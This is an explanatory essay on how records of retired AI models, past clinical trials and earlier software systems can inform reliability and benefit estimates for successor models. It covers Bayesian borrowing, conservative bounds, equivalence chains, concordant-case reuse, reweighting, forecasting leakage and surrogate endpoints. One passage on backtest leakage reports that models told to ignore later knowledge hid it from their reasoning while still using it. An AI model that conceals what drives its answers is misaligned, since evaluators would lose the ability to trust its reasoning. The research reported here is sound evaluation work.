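Medical statisticians often run into this limit when they reuse patients from old trials. *Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials*, a 2010 paper, identifies variation between trials as the main influence on how many new patients the old ones are worth, and on the most they could ever be worth. Gsteiger, Neuenschwander and colleagues (2013) found that 1,936 control patients (the comparison group) from nine past multiple sclerosis trials were worth only about 45 new ones. A more uniform group of 412 patients from five trials was worth about 63. In an example from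 Röver and Friede, a heart failure trial with 3,445 patients is worth 399 patients in the trial that follows it.

Some of the variation has causes other than the product. *Bayesian dynamic borrowing in group-sequential design for medical device studies* lists four earlier studies of the same device, with 983 patients in all. The share of patients who had the event the researchers were counting ranged from about 3 percent to 17 percent across the studies. Two equally good AI models could likewise have quite different records if different people used them for different work. Unless statisticians adjust for these differences in use, the spread between models will look larger than it is, and the old record will look less valuable.

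### Measuring the spread

The calculation above treats the spread of 0.05 as known, but developers and their customers would have to estimate it. Röver and Friede explain that a single predecessor provides no information about how much models vary, so anyone relying on one has to assume a value for the spread. Their figure of 399 patients depends on such an assumption.

Even several predecessors give only a rough estimate of how much a developer's success rates vary from model to model. Suppose that five retired models, all measured perfectly, have success rates with a standard deviation of 0.05. If rates follow a normal distribution, the 95 percent confidence interval for the developer's true standard deviation runs from 0.03 to 0.14. Across that interval, the maximum value of the old data falls from about 280 cases to 12. Few developers will have complete outcomes for even five models if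 those outcomes take several years.

In a hierarchical analysis of the kind that FDA describes, a new study borrows a lot from earlier studies if its results resemble theirs, and little or nothing if they are very different. *Frequentist-calibrated Bayesian group sequential design with dynamic borrowing* (2026) proposes a further safeguard, which is to cap the weight of the old data at the size of the current trial. Both rules are sensible for a trial that is already producing results. But a developer's old record is most useful before a new AI model's slow outcomes arrive, when there are no new results to compare with it and a cap equal to the current sample would give it no weight at all.

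### Three perfect predecessors

Rare failures need a separate calculation, because nearly every product may have a clean record. Littlewood and Wright (1995), in *A Bayesian Model that Combines Disparate Evidence*, imagined a developer whose three earlier products had each handled ten million demands without failing. (A demand is an occasion on which the product has to act.) They asked how likely the developer's fourth product was to handle its first ten million demands without failing.

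For several priors meant to represent someone with little initial opinion, the answer was about 75 percent. If the fourth product had handled ten million demands without failing, and nothing was known about its predecessors, its chance of getting through another ten million was between 94 and 96 percent. With both kinds of evidence, the chance rose to 98 or 99 percent. One product's own record was therefore more informative than the records of three others combined, but the older products' records still helped. In one example, they cut the remaining risk of failure from 4 percent to 1 percent.

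Littlewood and Wright suspected that the 75 percent reflected a simple limit. If k predecessors all have very long clean records, the chance that the next product matches them seems to approach k ÷ (k + 1), however long those records are. A developer would need 99 such predecessors to be 99 percent sure of the next product, which would take more than 16 years at one release every two months.

Their calculation depends on the products being similar, by which they mean that an assessor who had to guess which would be more reliable, before either went into use, would have no preference. The products can still have different failure rates. The FDA applies much the same test to clinical trials, and adds that experts should have no reason to predict the direction of any difference.

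AI models don't pass this test very well. Developers usually release a new model because they expect it to be better than the last. Statisticians can sometimes adjust for a predictable difference, but they then have to estimate the improvement as well. Assuming that the new model is no better than the old ones isn't cautious, even though it sounds that way.

### Confidence that the successor is no worse

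Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, studied a simpler situation, in which a new system replaces an old one and does the same job in the same environment. For example, a nuclear plant might replace the software that shuts down its reactor in an emergency. An assessor with long experience of the old system states their confidence, as a probability c, that the new one is "not worse than the existing system," meaning that it is no more likely to fail on a random demand.

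Few people could justify a complete prior for the failure rates of two systems and the relation between them, so Littlewood and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the most pessimistic answer consistent with them.

Suppose first that the assessor knows the old system's failure probability, pA. With probability c, the new system is no worse, so its failure probability is at most pA. With probability 1 − c, it is worse. Nothing the assessor has said limits how much worse, so the pessimistic assumption is that it fails every time. The worst case for its expected failure probability is the weighted average of the two:

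c × pA + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − pA)c

If pA is 0.001 and c is 0.9, this comes to about 0.101. The old system failed once in a thousand demands, but an assessor can safely promise only that its replacement will fail no more than roughly once in ten. Nearly all of that figure comes from the 10 percent doubt about whether the replacement is as good.

A few tests remove most of this pessimism, because a system that always fails can't pass any. The next table shows how quickly the worst case improves as the new system passes tests without failing. Here the assessor is 99 percent confident that the old system's failure probability is below 0.001, rather than knowing it exactly. This added uncertainty raises the starting figure for c = 0.9 from 0.101 to 0.111.

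| Confidence that the new system is no worse | Before testing | After 10 clean tests | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.111 | 0.00513 | 0.00104 | 0.001 |
| 99 percent | 0.021 | 0.00171 | 0.00101 | 0.001 |
| 100 percent | 0.011 | 0.00135 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Ten tests reduce the worst case in the first row by a factor of more than 20. That would make the old record valuable for many uses, because ten clean tests prove very little on their own but support a claim of about one failure in 200 when combined with a predecessor's good record.

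The improvement then stops at 0.001, however many more tests the new system passes. This happens because the assessor said only that the old system's failure probability was below 0.001 and that the new system was probably no worse. Both statements would be true if each system failed at a rate of almost exactly 0.001. A system with that failure rate would have less than one chance in 20,000 of passing 10,000 tests, but the assessor never assigned any probability to a lower rate, so the pessimistic calculation can't produce one. Someone who ignored the old system could use the 3 ÷ r formula to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the new one fails less than 3 times in 10,000.

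The assessor can fix this by specifying more about the old system. If the assessor can defend a 50 percent chance that the old system has no faults, then with c at 90 percent, 10,000 clean tests reduce the worst case to 0.000037. That assumption might be reasonable for a simple reactor shutdown program, but it isn't credible for a large language model. An assessor of AI would instead need a full distribution for the old model's failure rate, including the probability that the rate is far below 0.001.

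### Why the old system's distribution is too optimistic

An assessor who has a full distribution for the old system and is certain that the new system is no worse could use that distribution as the prior for the new one, then update it with the new system's tests. Littlewood and colleagues show that this shortcut is too optimistic, even though it gives the new system no credit for any improvement.

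In one of their examples, the assessor's beliefs about the old system follow a Beta(0.9, 900) distribution, a standard curve for an unknown probability, with a mean in this case of about 0.001. Updating it for clean tests is easy, since each one adds 1 to the second number. After 10,000 clean tests, the shortcut gives an expected failure probability of

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 900 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0000826

The most pessimistic answer consistent with the same beliefs is 0.000138, about two-thirds higher, even though the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one.

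An improvement can make a bad system harder to detect. Suppose the old system was so poor that it failed once in 100 demands. An equally poor replacement would almost certainly fail at least once in 10,000 tests, so a clean result rules it out. If the replacement instead fails only once in 4,200 demands, it has about a 9 percent chance of passing all 10,000 tests, so a clean result is much weaker evidence against it. An assessor who assumes that the two systems have the same distribution overlooks systems that are just good enough to pass, and becomes confident too soon.

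AI developers tend to fix the failures they notice, so they should take seriously the possibility that a new model makes fewer obvious mistakes but keeps the subtle ones. A short trial of such a model would reveal less than the same trial of the old one.

The old record's usefulness also depends on how confident the assessor is in the improvement. With the same Beta distribution and c at 90 percent, 100,000 clean tests bring the worst case down to 0.000114. Without any old evidence, about 40,000 clean tests would be enough to claim a rate that low with 99 percent confidence, though the comparison is rough because one figure is an average and the other an upper bound. If the assessor is certain of the improvement, 100,000 clean tests support a figure of 0.0000263, which would take about 175,000 without the old record.

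So an assessor needs a good estimate of c, and Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on it. They suggest that programmers fixing a bug usually do more good than harm, which makes 50 percent a cautious value. But with c at 50 percent, the worst case before testing is that the new system fails half the time. An AI developer could get a better estimate by counting how often its past releases made a particular use worse. If two of its last 20 had done so, 90 percent would be a natural starting point. Waymo's August 2025 release, which introduced the school-bus fault, would count as one that made things worse. This count needs outcomes from retired models, so the old record is evidence about both c and pA.

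### Evidence from earlier use

Engineers often call a product "proven in use" when it has worked well for years and so should be safe in a new application. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, extended the method to such claims. They report that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts this evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. They consider this too strict, because small changes rarely make a system drastically less reliable. They think a change makes old evidence less relevant, and that the difficulty is working out how much less.

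Their version covers a new system, a new environment, or both. They describe evidence that would support a claim of improvement. For example, the developer may have used methods known to produce fewer faults, repaired known defects, or added an independent safety monitor. The old environment may also have been harder than the new one, as when engineers test a product under stress.

But in an example with a driverless car, clean miles in one city first increased the worst-case confidence that the car would be safe in another, then reduced it after roughly 500 million miles. The assessor had said that the car was probably at least as safe in the second city as in the first, but had not ruled out that it would be less safe there precisely when it was extremely safe in the first. As evidence of extreme safety in the first city grew, the worst-case calculation gave more weight to this unlikely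 combination.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle*, removed the paradox with a stronger assumption: the assessor must believe that the new system is probably no worse *whatever* the old one's true failure rate. More good evidence about the old system then always helps. But until the new system has results of its own, even an unlimited clean record can't raise the worst-case confidence above the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse. If that is 95 percent, any confidence above 95 percent must come from testing the new system.

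This stronger assumption is easier to defend for some AI updates than for others. If a developer keeps a model as it is and adds a separate filter that blocks dangerous answers, the new system should fail only where the old one would have failed too, unless the filter itself causes new failures. A developer that trains a new model from scratch with better methods can claim only that models built the new way are usually better than models built the old way, so an unusually good old model might well have a worse successor.

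These methods make good use of limited evidence, but they can't replace it. In the mailing-list discussion that Koopman joined, a researcher who worked on the methods wrote that strong claims "remain hard to prove."

### Medical devices and chains of equivalence

Some laws already let a product rely on its predecessor. French railway law requires that any change leave the system at least as safe as it was. In the United States, manufacturers can bring many medical devices to market through a procedure called 510(k). As Littlewood and colleagues note, the manufacturer has to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one and raises no different questions of safety. Many devices cleared this way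 don't need a clinical trial of their own. Most of the AI-based medical devices that the FDA has authorized took this route.

The older device may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older one. Critics object that small differences can add up along such a chain. If each new device can fail 5 percent more often than the last and still count as equivalent, the failure rate could nearly double after 14 steps (1.05¹⁴ ≈ 1.98).

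A well-known example is a metal-on-metal hip implant that DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, sold in the United States after 510(k) clearance. DePuy recalled it worldwide in 2010, when registry data showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. In 2011, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that comparing a device with its predecessors could not establish that the device was safe and effective. The committee recommended replacing the 510(k) process, but FDA disagreed and kept it.

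Defenders of equivalence can reply that regulators don't rely on the comparison forever. Each device in the chain later collects its own results, and manufacturers can no longer cite a device as a precedent once FDA has ordered it off the market. This works well for faults that appear quickly, but if a fault is slow to appear, a dozen later devices may already trace back to the faulty device before anyone discovers the problem.

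A regulator could also require every new product to match the same well-tested original instead of the most recent one. The 5 percent allowance would then apply only once. For AI models, the developer would have to keep the original running or save enough of its outputs for later comparisons.

Small differences also add up only if most of them go in the same direction. In the hierarchical model, each AI model's success rate varies around the developer's average, so the fifteenth model differs from the first no more, on average, than the second does. If rates instead drift from one generation to the next, the gap can keep growing, and the hierarchical model will overstate how informative the oldest results are.

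The FDA doesn't accept equivalence to an earlier device for most high-risk devices, such as replacement heart valves. Their makers have to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. A similar rule for AI would let developers rely partly on earlier models' records where failures are common and tolerable, but would require direct evidence about the new model where a single failure could be catastrophic.

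## The case for reusing old outcomes where old and new models agree

Suppose a retired model advised a hospital to give a patient an extra scan, and the scan caught a cancer early. If the model's successor would have advised the same scan, this result counts in the successor's favour too, because the scan helped the patient whichever model recommended it. People who take this view run the new model on the old cases and use the outcomes only of concordant cases, where both models give the same output. They therefore don't need to decide how similar the two models are overall.

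Websites have long tested recommendation software in this way. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, described the method using logs from Yahoo's front page, which recorded the article each visitor saw and whether the visitor clicked on it. They tested a new algorithm by running it on these past visits and keeping only those where it chose the article the visitor had actually seen. They proved that if Yahoo had picked articles at random, the kept visits give the same results, on average, as running the algorithm live. But with 20 articles to choose from, only about one visit in 20 is kept.

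The random choice matters because an older algorithm that showed football stories only to football fans would leave no record of how anyone else responds to them. Medical AI leaves the same kind of gap. Researchers can choose at random which hospitals use a model, but they can't have it raise alarms at random because doctors would stop trusting it.

### Trust in the model

In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) worked out what a finished trial can reveal about a model that wasn't tested in it. In the trials they consider, researchers randomly assign hospitals or other groups of users to one of several models or to a control group without a model. Each model turns a patient's data into an output, such as an alert that the patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians decide how to respond, and the researchers record what happens to the patient.

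In the simplest version of the argument, the outcome depends only on the patient and the output. Chen and Oberst add the model's performance, such as its accuracy or false alarm rate, because clinicians pay more attention to a model that is usually right. Clinicians would soon ignore a system that raises an alert for every patient, so researchers would learn little from its results about the effect of an alert from a good model. If performance were left out, however, researchers could compare that system with a control group that gets no alerts and have outcomes to match every output of any future alerting model.

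Chen and Oberst then make three assumptions:

- For a fixed output, better performance never makes a patient's outcome worse.
- Some outputs are neutral, such as raising no alert or deferring to the doctor. Clinicians then act as they would without a model, so its performance makes no difference.
- Outcomes have a known minimum and maximum, such as 0 for death and 1 for survival.

For each patient, the researchers look for a model from an earlier trial that gave the same output as the new model. The conclusions they can draw depend on how well the earlier model performed.

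| Who gave the same output in the trial | Lowest possible average outcome | Highest possible average outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Any model or the control group, if the output is neutral | Trial average | Trial average |
| A model that performs equally well | Trial average | Trial average |
| Only models that perform worse | Trial average | 1 |
| Only models that perform better | 0 | Trial average |
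| Both worse and better models | Average under the worse models | Average under the better models |
| Nobody | 0 | 1 |

Averaging over all patients gives a lower and an upper bound on how patients would fare under the new model. Chen and Oberst prove that this range is the narrowest their assumptions allow.

### What the disagreements leave unknown

Suppose that a trialled model and its successor perform equally well and give the same output for 80 percent of patients. Outcomes run from 0 to 1, and those patients had an average outcome of 0.70. Nobody knows what the new model's outputs would have done for the other 20 percent, so their average could be anything from 0 to 1:

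lowest value = 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.56

highest value = 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76

If the models agree on only 30 percent of patients, the range runs from 0.21 to 0.91, which is hardly worth knowing. The next table adds the more usual case in which the new model performs better than the old one. The old results then provide a floor but no ceiling, since greater trust might improve outcomes even where the outputs are identical. (It assumes that none of the outputs are neutral.)

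| Share of patients with the same output | Range if both models perform equally well | Range if the new model performs better |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 0.67 to 0.72 | 0.67 to 1 |
| 80 percent | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.56 to 1 |
| 50 percent | 0.35 to 0.85 | 0.35 to 1 |
| 30 percent | 0.21 to 0.91 | 0.21 to 1 |

A larger trial would not narrow these ranges, because the uncertainty comes from outputs that no patient received. Models probably agree more often on easy cases than on hard ones, so the average for the remaining patients may differ from 0.70.

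Agreement with the original model can also shrink over many releases. If each release changed 5 percent of the decisions that still matched the original model's, and no later release reversed those changes, about 49 percent would still match after 14 releases (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). A trial of the original model could therefore be strong evidence about the next model but weak evidence about the one in use when the results arrive.

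### Why Chen and Oberst advise trialling several models

A floor can be enough to justify switching to a new model. Chen and Oberst show this with a simulation of four equally large groups of patients. One trialled model raised alerts for the second group, and another raised them for the third and fourth. They then considered two models that had not been in the trial. Model A raised alerts for the second, third and fourth groups, and model B for the first and second. (The letters are added for convenience.)

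Patients in the first group were the most likely to develop the disease, but alerts helped them little, as could happen if their doctors were already watching them closely. Under the probabilities Chen and Oberst chose, model B predicted the disease correctly for 62.5 percent of patients and model A for 47.5 percent. But 71 percent of patients would survive under model A and 48 percent under model B, so fewer patients would survive if a hospital picked the more accurate model.

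The trial data imply that between about 70 and 83 percent of patients would survive under model A, compared with 57 percent under the better of the two trialled models. Model A was therefore a clear improvement, although no patient had ever been treated with it. The data could show this because the two trialled models had, between them, already raised every alert that model A would raise. Model B raised alerts that neither trialled model had raised, so its range was wider, at 36 to 63 percent.

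This is why Chen and Oberst recommend including several models in a trial, with different outputs and a reasonable spread of performance. A developer could use variants of its current model to cover decisions a later model might make. Before any trialled model is retired, researchers should also record the output it would have given for every patient, including those in other trial groups, because the bounds depend on those outputs.

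A trial of several models can also refute the first two assumptions. Researchers compare patients for whom two models gave the same output. If patients under the better model did worse by more than chance would explain, the first assumption is false. If both models gave a neutral output and outcomes still differed, the second is false. Passing these tests doesn't prove the assumptions will hold for a future model.

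Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), from Oberst's own group, have since argued in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* that the first assumption is probably false outside a narrow range of uses. Doctors who trust a model are more likely to follow its mistakes, so the same wrong diagnosis could do more harm when it comes from a better model. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that better performance improves outcomes when the output is correct and worsens them when it is wrong. That seems more realistic, and it means a successor's better reputation can do harm even where it agrees with the old model, if both are wrong.

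### BRIDGE, a trial that reuses old patients

Bounds describe what researchers don't know about the new model. Another option is to collect the missing outcomes. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, propose a trial design called BRIDGE for models that flag high-risk patients for some intervention, such as an MRI scan after a mammogram. It sorts the patients whom the new model flags into two strata, or groups:

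- Concordant patients, whom the old model flags too.
- Discordant patients, whom only the new model flags.

The benefit of giving the intervention to the new model's high-risk patients is then a weighted average:

benefit = concordant share × benefit for concordant patients + discordant share × benefit for discordant patients

Researchers take the first benefit from the old trial as far as its data allow, and recruit new patients to measure the second.

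The method relies on exchangeability, which means that patients with the same characteristics and the same model output must have the same expected outcome in the old and new trials. Nercessian and colleagues provide a checklist for this. The two trials should recruit similar patients, define and measure outcomes identically, and offer similar interventions. Clinicians should follow the models' recommendations equally closely, and hospitals should measure the models' inputs in the same way. Changes in patients or medical practice can break these conditions even if both models stay the same.

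BRIDGE assumes that the same output always leads to the same care, so it doesn't account for doctors' trust in the model. This assumption is reasonable when the trial's rules determine who gets a scan, but less so when doctors at a hospital can choose how to respond to the output.

To see how much data a new trial could reuse, Nercessian and colleagues compared pairs of models on real patient records. For each pair, they counted how many of the new model's 5 percent highest-risk cases were also in the old model's top 5 percent.

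| Use | Old model | New model | Same prediction target? | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | ImgOnly DL | Mirai | Yes | 46.6 percent |
| Breast cancer | AI-Density | Mirai | No | 2.5 percent |
| Heart disease | ResNet | S4-ECG | Yes | 49.6 percent |
| Heart disease | SEER | S4-ECG | No | 14.2 percent |
| Sepsis | GRU-Dynamic | GRU-Full | Yes | 64.8 percent |
| Sepsis | LSTM-Full | GRU-Full | Yes | 52.3 percent |

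Two unrelated models would overlap by about 5 percent by chance. AI-Density, which estimates how dense a radiologist would judge the breast tissue to be, overlapped less than that with Mirai, which predicts cancer. A trial of one model can therefore be of little use for another, even when both read the same mammograms and come from the same team and dataset.

The models in the high-overlap pairs were closely related. ImgOnly DL was a precursor of Mirai, and its developers trained it on a subset of Mirai's data. Even so, ImgOnly DL had not flagged about half of the patients Mirai flagged. If each model flags 5 percent of patients and 46.6 percent of those flagged by one are also flagged by the other, the two make the same decision for about 95 percent of all patients. But most of that agreement concerns people whom neither model flags, and their outcomes don't show whether flagged patients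 benefit from an MRI scan. Anyone who reports that two models agree should therefore specify which cases they agree on.

Using more than one old model can increase the overlap with the new one. Among the patients GRU-Full rated at highest risk of sepsis, 75.2 percent were also in the top 5 percent of at least one of two earlier models. For breast cancer, adding AI-Density to ImgOnly DL raised the overlap only from 46.6 to 48.2 percent.

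Nercessian and colleagues then simulated a trial of Mirai. They assumed that 2 percent of high-risk patients would develop the cancers counted in the trial, and that MRI scans would reduce that rate by 30 percent. A conventional trial would need 20,392 patients. After a completed trial of ImgOnly DL, researchers could reuse 9,503 records and recruit 10,889 patients, 46.6 percent fewer. At $1,500 a scan, they would save about $2.85 million.

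This makes the trial cheaper but doesn't remove the outcome delay. Researchers count advanced cancers over three years, so they would still have to follow the last of the new patients for that long. If a new model is released every six months, six would come out in that time. Researchers also have to run the old model on the new patients to sort them into strata. They can do this with Mirai and ImgOnly DL, whose code is public, but usually not with a retired commercial model.

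### Text, code and molecules

Chen and Oberst's bounds and BRIDGE work best for models with few possible outputs, such as whether or not to flag a patient, because two such models will often agree. Two models that write essays, programs or molecular structures will rarely produce the same output. Even if they have a 99 percent chance of choosing the same word at each step, their chance of producing the same 500 words is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent.

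Statisticians call the general requirement overlap. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) defines it as the old model having had some chance of producing any output that the new one might produce. If this holds, researchers can weight each old result by how likely the new model is to produce that output relative to the old model, so an output that the new model is twice as likely to produce counts double. But if the old model hardly ever produced the outputs that the new one favours, a few chance matches will dominate the estimate.

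Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested reweighting on 4,961 questions that people had asked chatbots. They treated answers from one version of the Llama model as the old record and tried to rank five configurations, including a larger Llama and one instructed to be unhelpful. Even after adjustments to stabilize the weights, reweighting ordered pairs of configurations correctly only 47 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

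To find out why, they defined a region of typical answers for each configuration, containing 90 percent of the answers it would write. For configurations that differed from the original, only 19 to 49 percent of the old answers fell inside this region. They also had trouble calculating how likely each model was to write a given answer. Delay did not cause the failure, because the outcomes in this test were grades from GPT-5, which arrive immediately. Slow outcomes would make the problem worse, because researchers would have fewer of them.

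A possible solution is to match answers by meaning instead of exact wording. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) converts each question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then weights the old answers so that, as a group, they resemble the new model's answers as closely as possible. An AI grader scores the new answers, and the method uses the weighted human judgments of the old ones to correct the grader's errors.

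This method estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to those of rival models with an average error of 3 to 5 percentage points, compared with 41 for ordinary reweighting. On another dataset, its error was 7 to 10 points. These results are good evidence that old judgments can be useful even when no two answers match word for word.

However, the method works only if the AI grader's errors change gradually as the meaning of an answer changes. That is plausible for people's preferences between chatbot answers, but less so for software, where one wrong character can crash a program. Littlewood and Strigini made the same objection to reasoning from one program to another. Chemistry has similar problems, as Insilico found when it had to keep revising its first compounds. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) uses similarity more cautiously, assuming a limit on how much outcomes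 can differ between similar cases and reporting a range instead of a single estimate.

It may also help to compare decisions at a coarser level. Two models will almost never design the same molecule, but both might choose TNIK as the target for pulmonary fibrosis. If rentosertib succeeds in phase 3, that will be evidence for any model that makes the same choice. It will be much weaker evidence that the new model's own molecule is safe, since two drugs can act on the same protein and have different side effects.

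### Where the new model does better

If a successor gives better advice than its predecessor, some of its advice must be different, and no old outcomes exist for that advice. The cases where the two models agree can show that the successor has kept much of what the old model did well, but not how good the new advice is, which is mostly what a hospital considering an upgrade wants to know.

New failures also occur where outputs differ. Comparing only cases where Waymo's software versions behaved identically would have excluded the school-bus incidents of 2025. Testers can still use the list of disagreements to decide where to focus.

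Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues found a way to use cases where the old and new models disagree, provided the correct answer is known. They assume that a correct output never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. If the new model is right about a patient and the old one was wrong, the old outcome is therefore a lower bound on how well the patient would have done under the new model. If the old model was right and the new one is wrong, it is an upper bound.

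They tested this with the characteristics of real defendants from an experiment in which judges saw risk scores before setting bail, but they simulated the decisions and outcomes. The trialled model flagged 28.1 percent of defendants, and a less cautious new version flagged 80.2 percent. On a scale from 0 to 1, Chen and Oberst's method left a range 0.70 wide for the new version. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, the range narrowed to 0.33. For another new model, which flagged 45.6 percent, it narrowed from 0.36 to 0.12. Both narrower ranges contained the true value, which they knew from the simulation.

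These are large gains, but they depend on knowing the right answer for everyone. In the simulation, the right answer was whether a defendant would miss a court date if released without bail. A real court never learns this about defendants who had to post bail. Diagnosis suits the method better, because later tests often establish what disease the patient had. For an untested drug or a new line of research, nobody knows the right answer until someone tests the drug or does the research.

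### Replaying past cases

Some outcomes, such as the winner of an election or a tumour that shows up on a later scan, don't depend on the model's output. Researchers can therefore keep using the same test cases after a model is replaced. They give the new model the information available at the time and score every answer, including those that differ from the old model's. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends reusing task definitions, reference answers and scoring rules across releases, but collecting new outputs whenever a model changes materially.

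Replay also avoids the outcome delay. If a patient scanned in 2025 is found to have a tumour in 2026, researchers can immediately use that scan to test a model released in 2026. The main risk is leakage, where the result was already available to the model, usually in its training data.

Even a little leakage can distort a score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows this for forecasts under the Brier score, which squares the error, so lower is better. Suppose a model without leakage would give an event a 40 percent chance, and the event happened. The error is 0.6 and the score is 0.36. If a vague memory of the result moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70 percent, the error falls to 0.3 and the score to 0.09. That is 75 percent of the improvement the model would get from knowing the answer.

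The usual check for leakage is whether a model does better on events from before its training cutoff, the date its training data end. Zhang and Stadie show that this doesn't work. They tested five leading models only on questions settled after their cutoffs, so the models could not have learned any of the answers. Four still did better on the older of these questions, by enough to fail the check. They had more relevant background knowledge about events soon after their cutoffs, and that advantage looks the same as leakage.

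Two other comparisons can separate them. A sudden drop in performance at the training cutoff suggests leakage, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually around that date, while memorized answers stop there. Researchers can also use a second model whose training ended before any of the events. If its performance changes over time in the same way as the new model's would without leakage, any extra advantage the new model has on older questions is probably due to leakage. An older model from the same developer is a natural choice, which is a reason to keep retired models available.

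*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that models told to ignore what they knew about later events could avoid mentioning those events in their reasoning while their forecasts still benefited from the knowledge. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that researchers often write questions about past events from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened, so a model can score well by guessing that unusual events occurred.

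Search tools are another source of leaks. *ForecastGym* (2026) tested several that are advertised as returning only pages from before a chosen date. In one, 61 percent of the results had no date, and in another, 12 percent came from after the chosen date. Using such tools, Gemini forecast better than the prediction market had at the time. To prevent these leaks, *ForecastGym* saved the search results while the questions were still open and gave every later model the same ones. GPT-6.1 Sol, released after all the questions had been settled, then performed about as well as the best earlier models, with no sign that the answers had leaked.

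In *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?*, Siu, Liang and colleagues (2026) replayed drug development by asking six open models which proteins would enter a first clinical trial for a given disease in the following year. They measured how often a model ranked a protein that did enter a trial above one that didn't, so guessing would score 50 percent. Without extra evidence, the models scored 72 to 77 percent. Ranking proteins by their number of past trials for related diseases scored 75 percent.

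Evidence from before the decision added little. When Siu and colleagues supplied the newest database instead, scores rose as high as 94 percent, because that database contained a record of the trial itself for most of the correct answers. Memory seems to have played a smaller part, since the models did almost as well on trials that began after their training cutoffs.

Like Insilico's own time machine test, this replay measures which targets companies chose to pursue. It takes longer to learn whether the resulting drugs work, and old cases show this only for drugs that someone has tested. If a new model proposes a target that no company has tried, a replay can't show whether the target is a good one.

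## The case for using early signals in place of late outcomes

A new drug target has no old cases to replay, but researchers can test a molecule aimed at it and measure how patients respond in the first few months. People who favour early signals would use the records of retired models to interpret those measurements. For example, if retired models had designed 50 lung drugs, researchers could use each patient's records to measure how well lung capacity after 12 weeks predicts survival after five years. If that relation depends on the disease and not on the model that designed the drug, it should also hold for a drug designed by this year's model.

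When researchers use early signals, the new model doesn't have to resemble the old ones, succeed as often or give the same outputs. For molecules, programs and essays, this is more promising than matching outputs, which are rarely identical. The failures of retired models are also as useful as their successes, because researchers need to know which early results come before bad outcomes and which come before good ones.

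### What makes a signal valid

A signal can correlate strongly with an outcome and still be a bad substitute for it. Prentice's *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989) proposed a strict definition, under which an early measurement is a valid surrogate only if a test of whether a treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. This essentially requires that once researchers know a patient's early result, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't improve their prediction of the outcome. In a comparison of AI models, the choice of model takes the place of the treatment.

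An invented example shows what can go wrong. Patients with irregular heartbeats die more often, so a company develops a drug to suppress the irregular beats and gives it to 1,000 of 2,000 patients.

| | Deaths, irregular heartbeat | Deaths, regular heartbeat | Deaths, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 50 of 500 (10 percent) | 20 of 500 (4 percent) | 70 of 1,000 (7 percent) |
| With the drug | 30 of 200 (15 percent) | 72 of 800 (9 percent) | 102 of 1,000 (10.2 percent) |

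The drug raises the share of patients with a regular heartbeat from 50 to 80 percent, and in both rows patients with a regular heartbeat are less likely to die than the others. Someone who applied the death rates without the drug to the new share would predict that 5.2 percent of treated patients will die (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4). But the drug also damages the heart, which adds 5 percentage points to every treated patient's risk of death, so deaths rise. Prentice's condition fails here because patients with a regular heartbeat die at different rates with and without the drug.

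Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes one example, a heart drug that regulators approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats. Later trials found that it increased cardiac deaths.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions from the statistician Tyler VanderWeele for judging whether a signal might mislead in this way:

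- Could the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the signal, as in the example?
- Could something else cause both the signal and the outcome? People with more free time use a website more this week and are also more likely to be using it next year, but a change that increases this week's use doesn't give anyone more free time.
- Could the treatment improve the signal in one group of people while the outcome depends on the signal in another? A drug might shrink only the slow-growing tumours that would never have killed anyone.

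Proving that the signal causes the outcome doesn't rule out the surrogate paradox (*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, 2016).

### The surrogate index

One measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several into a single prediction of the late outcome. Their method has three steps:

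1. Using old data, fit a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements and from people's characteristics at the start.
2. In a new experiment, take the same early measurements and use the formula to predict each person's late outcome. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Compare the average prediction for people who received the new treatment with the average for those who did not.

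The simplest version of the formula is a weighted sum. Suppose that in old school records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with a 0.3 percentage point higher chance. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the predicted effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

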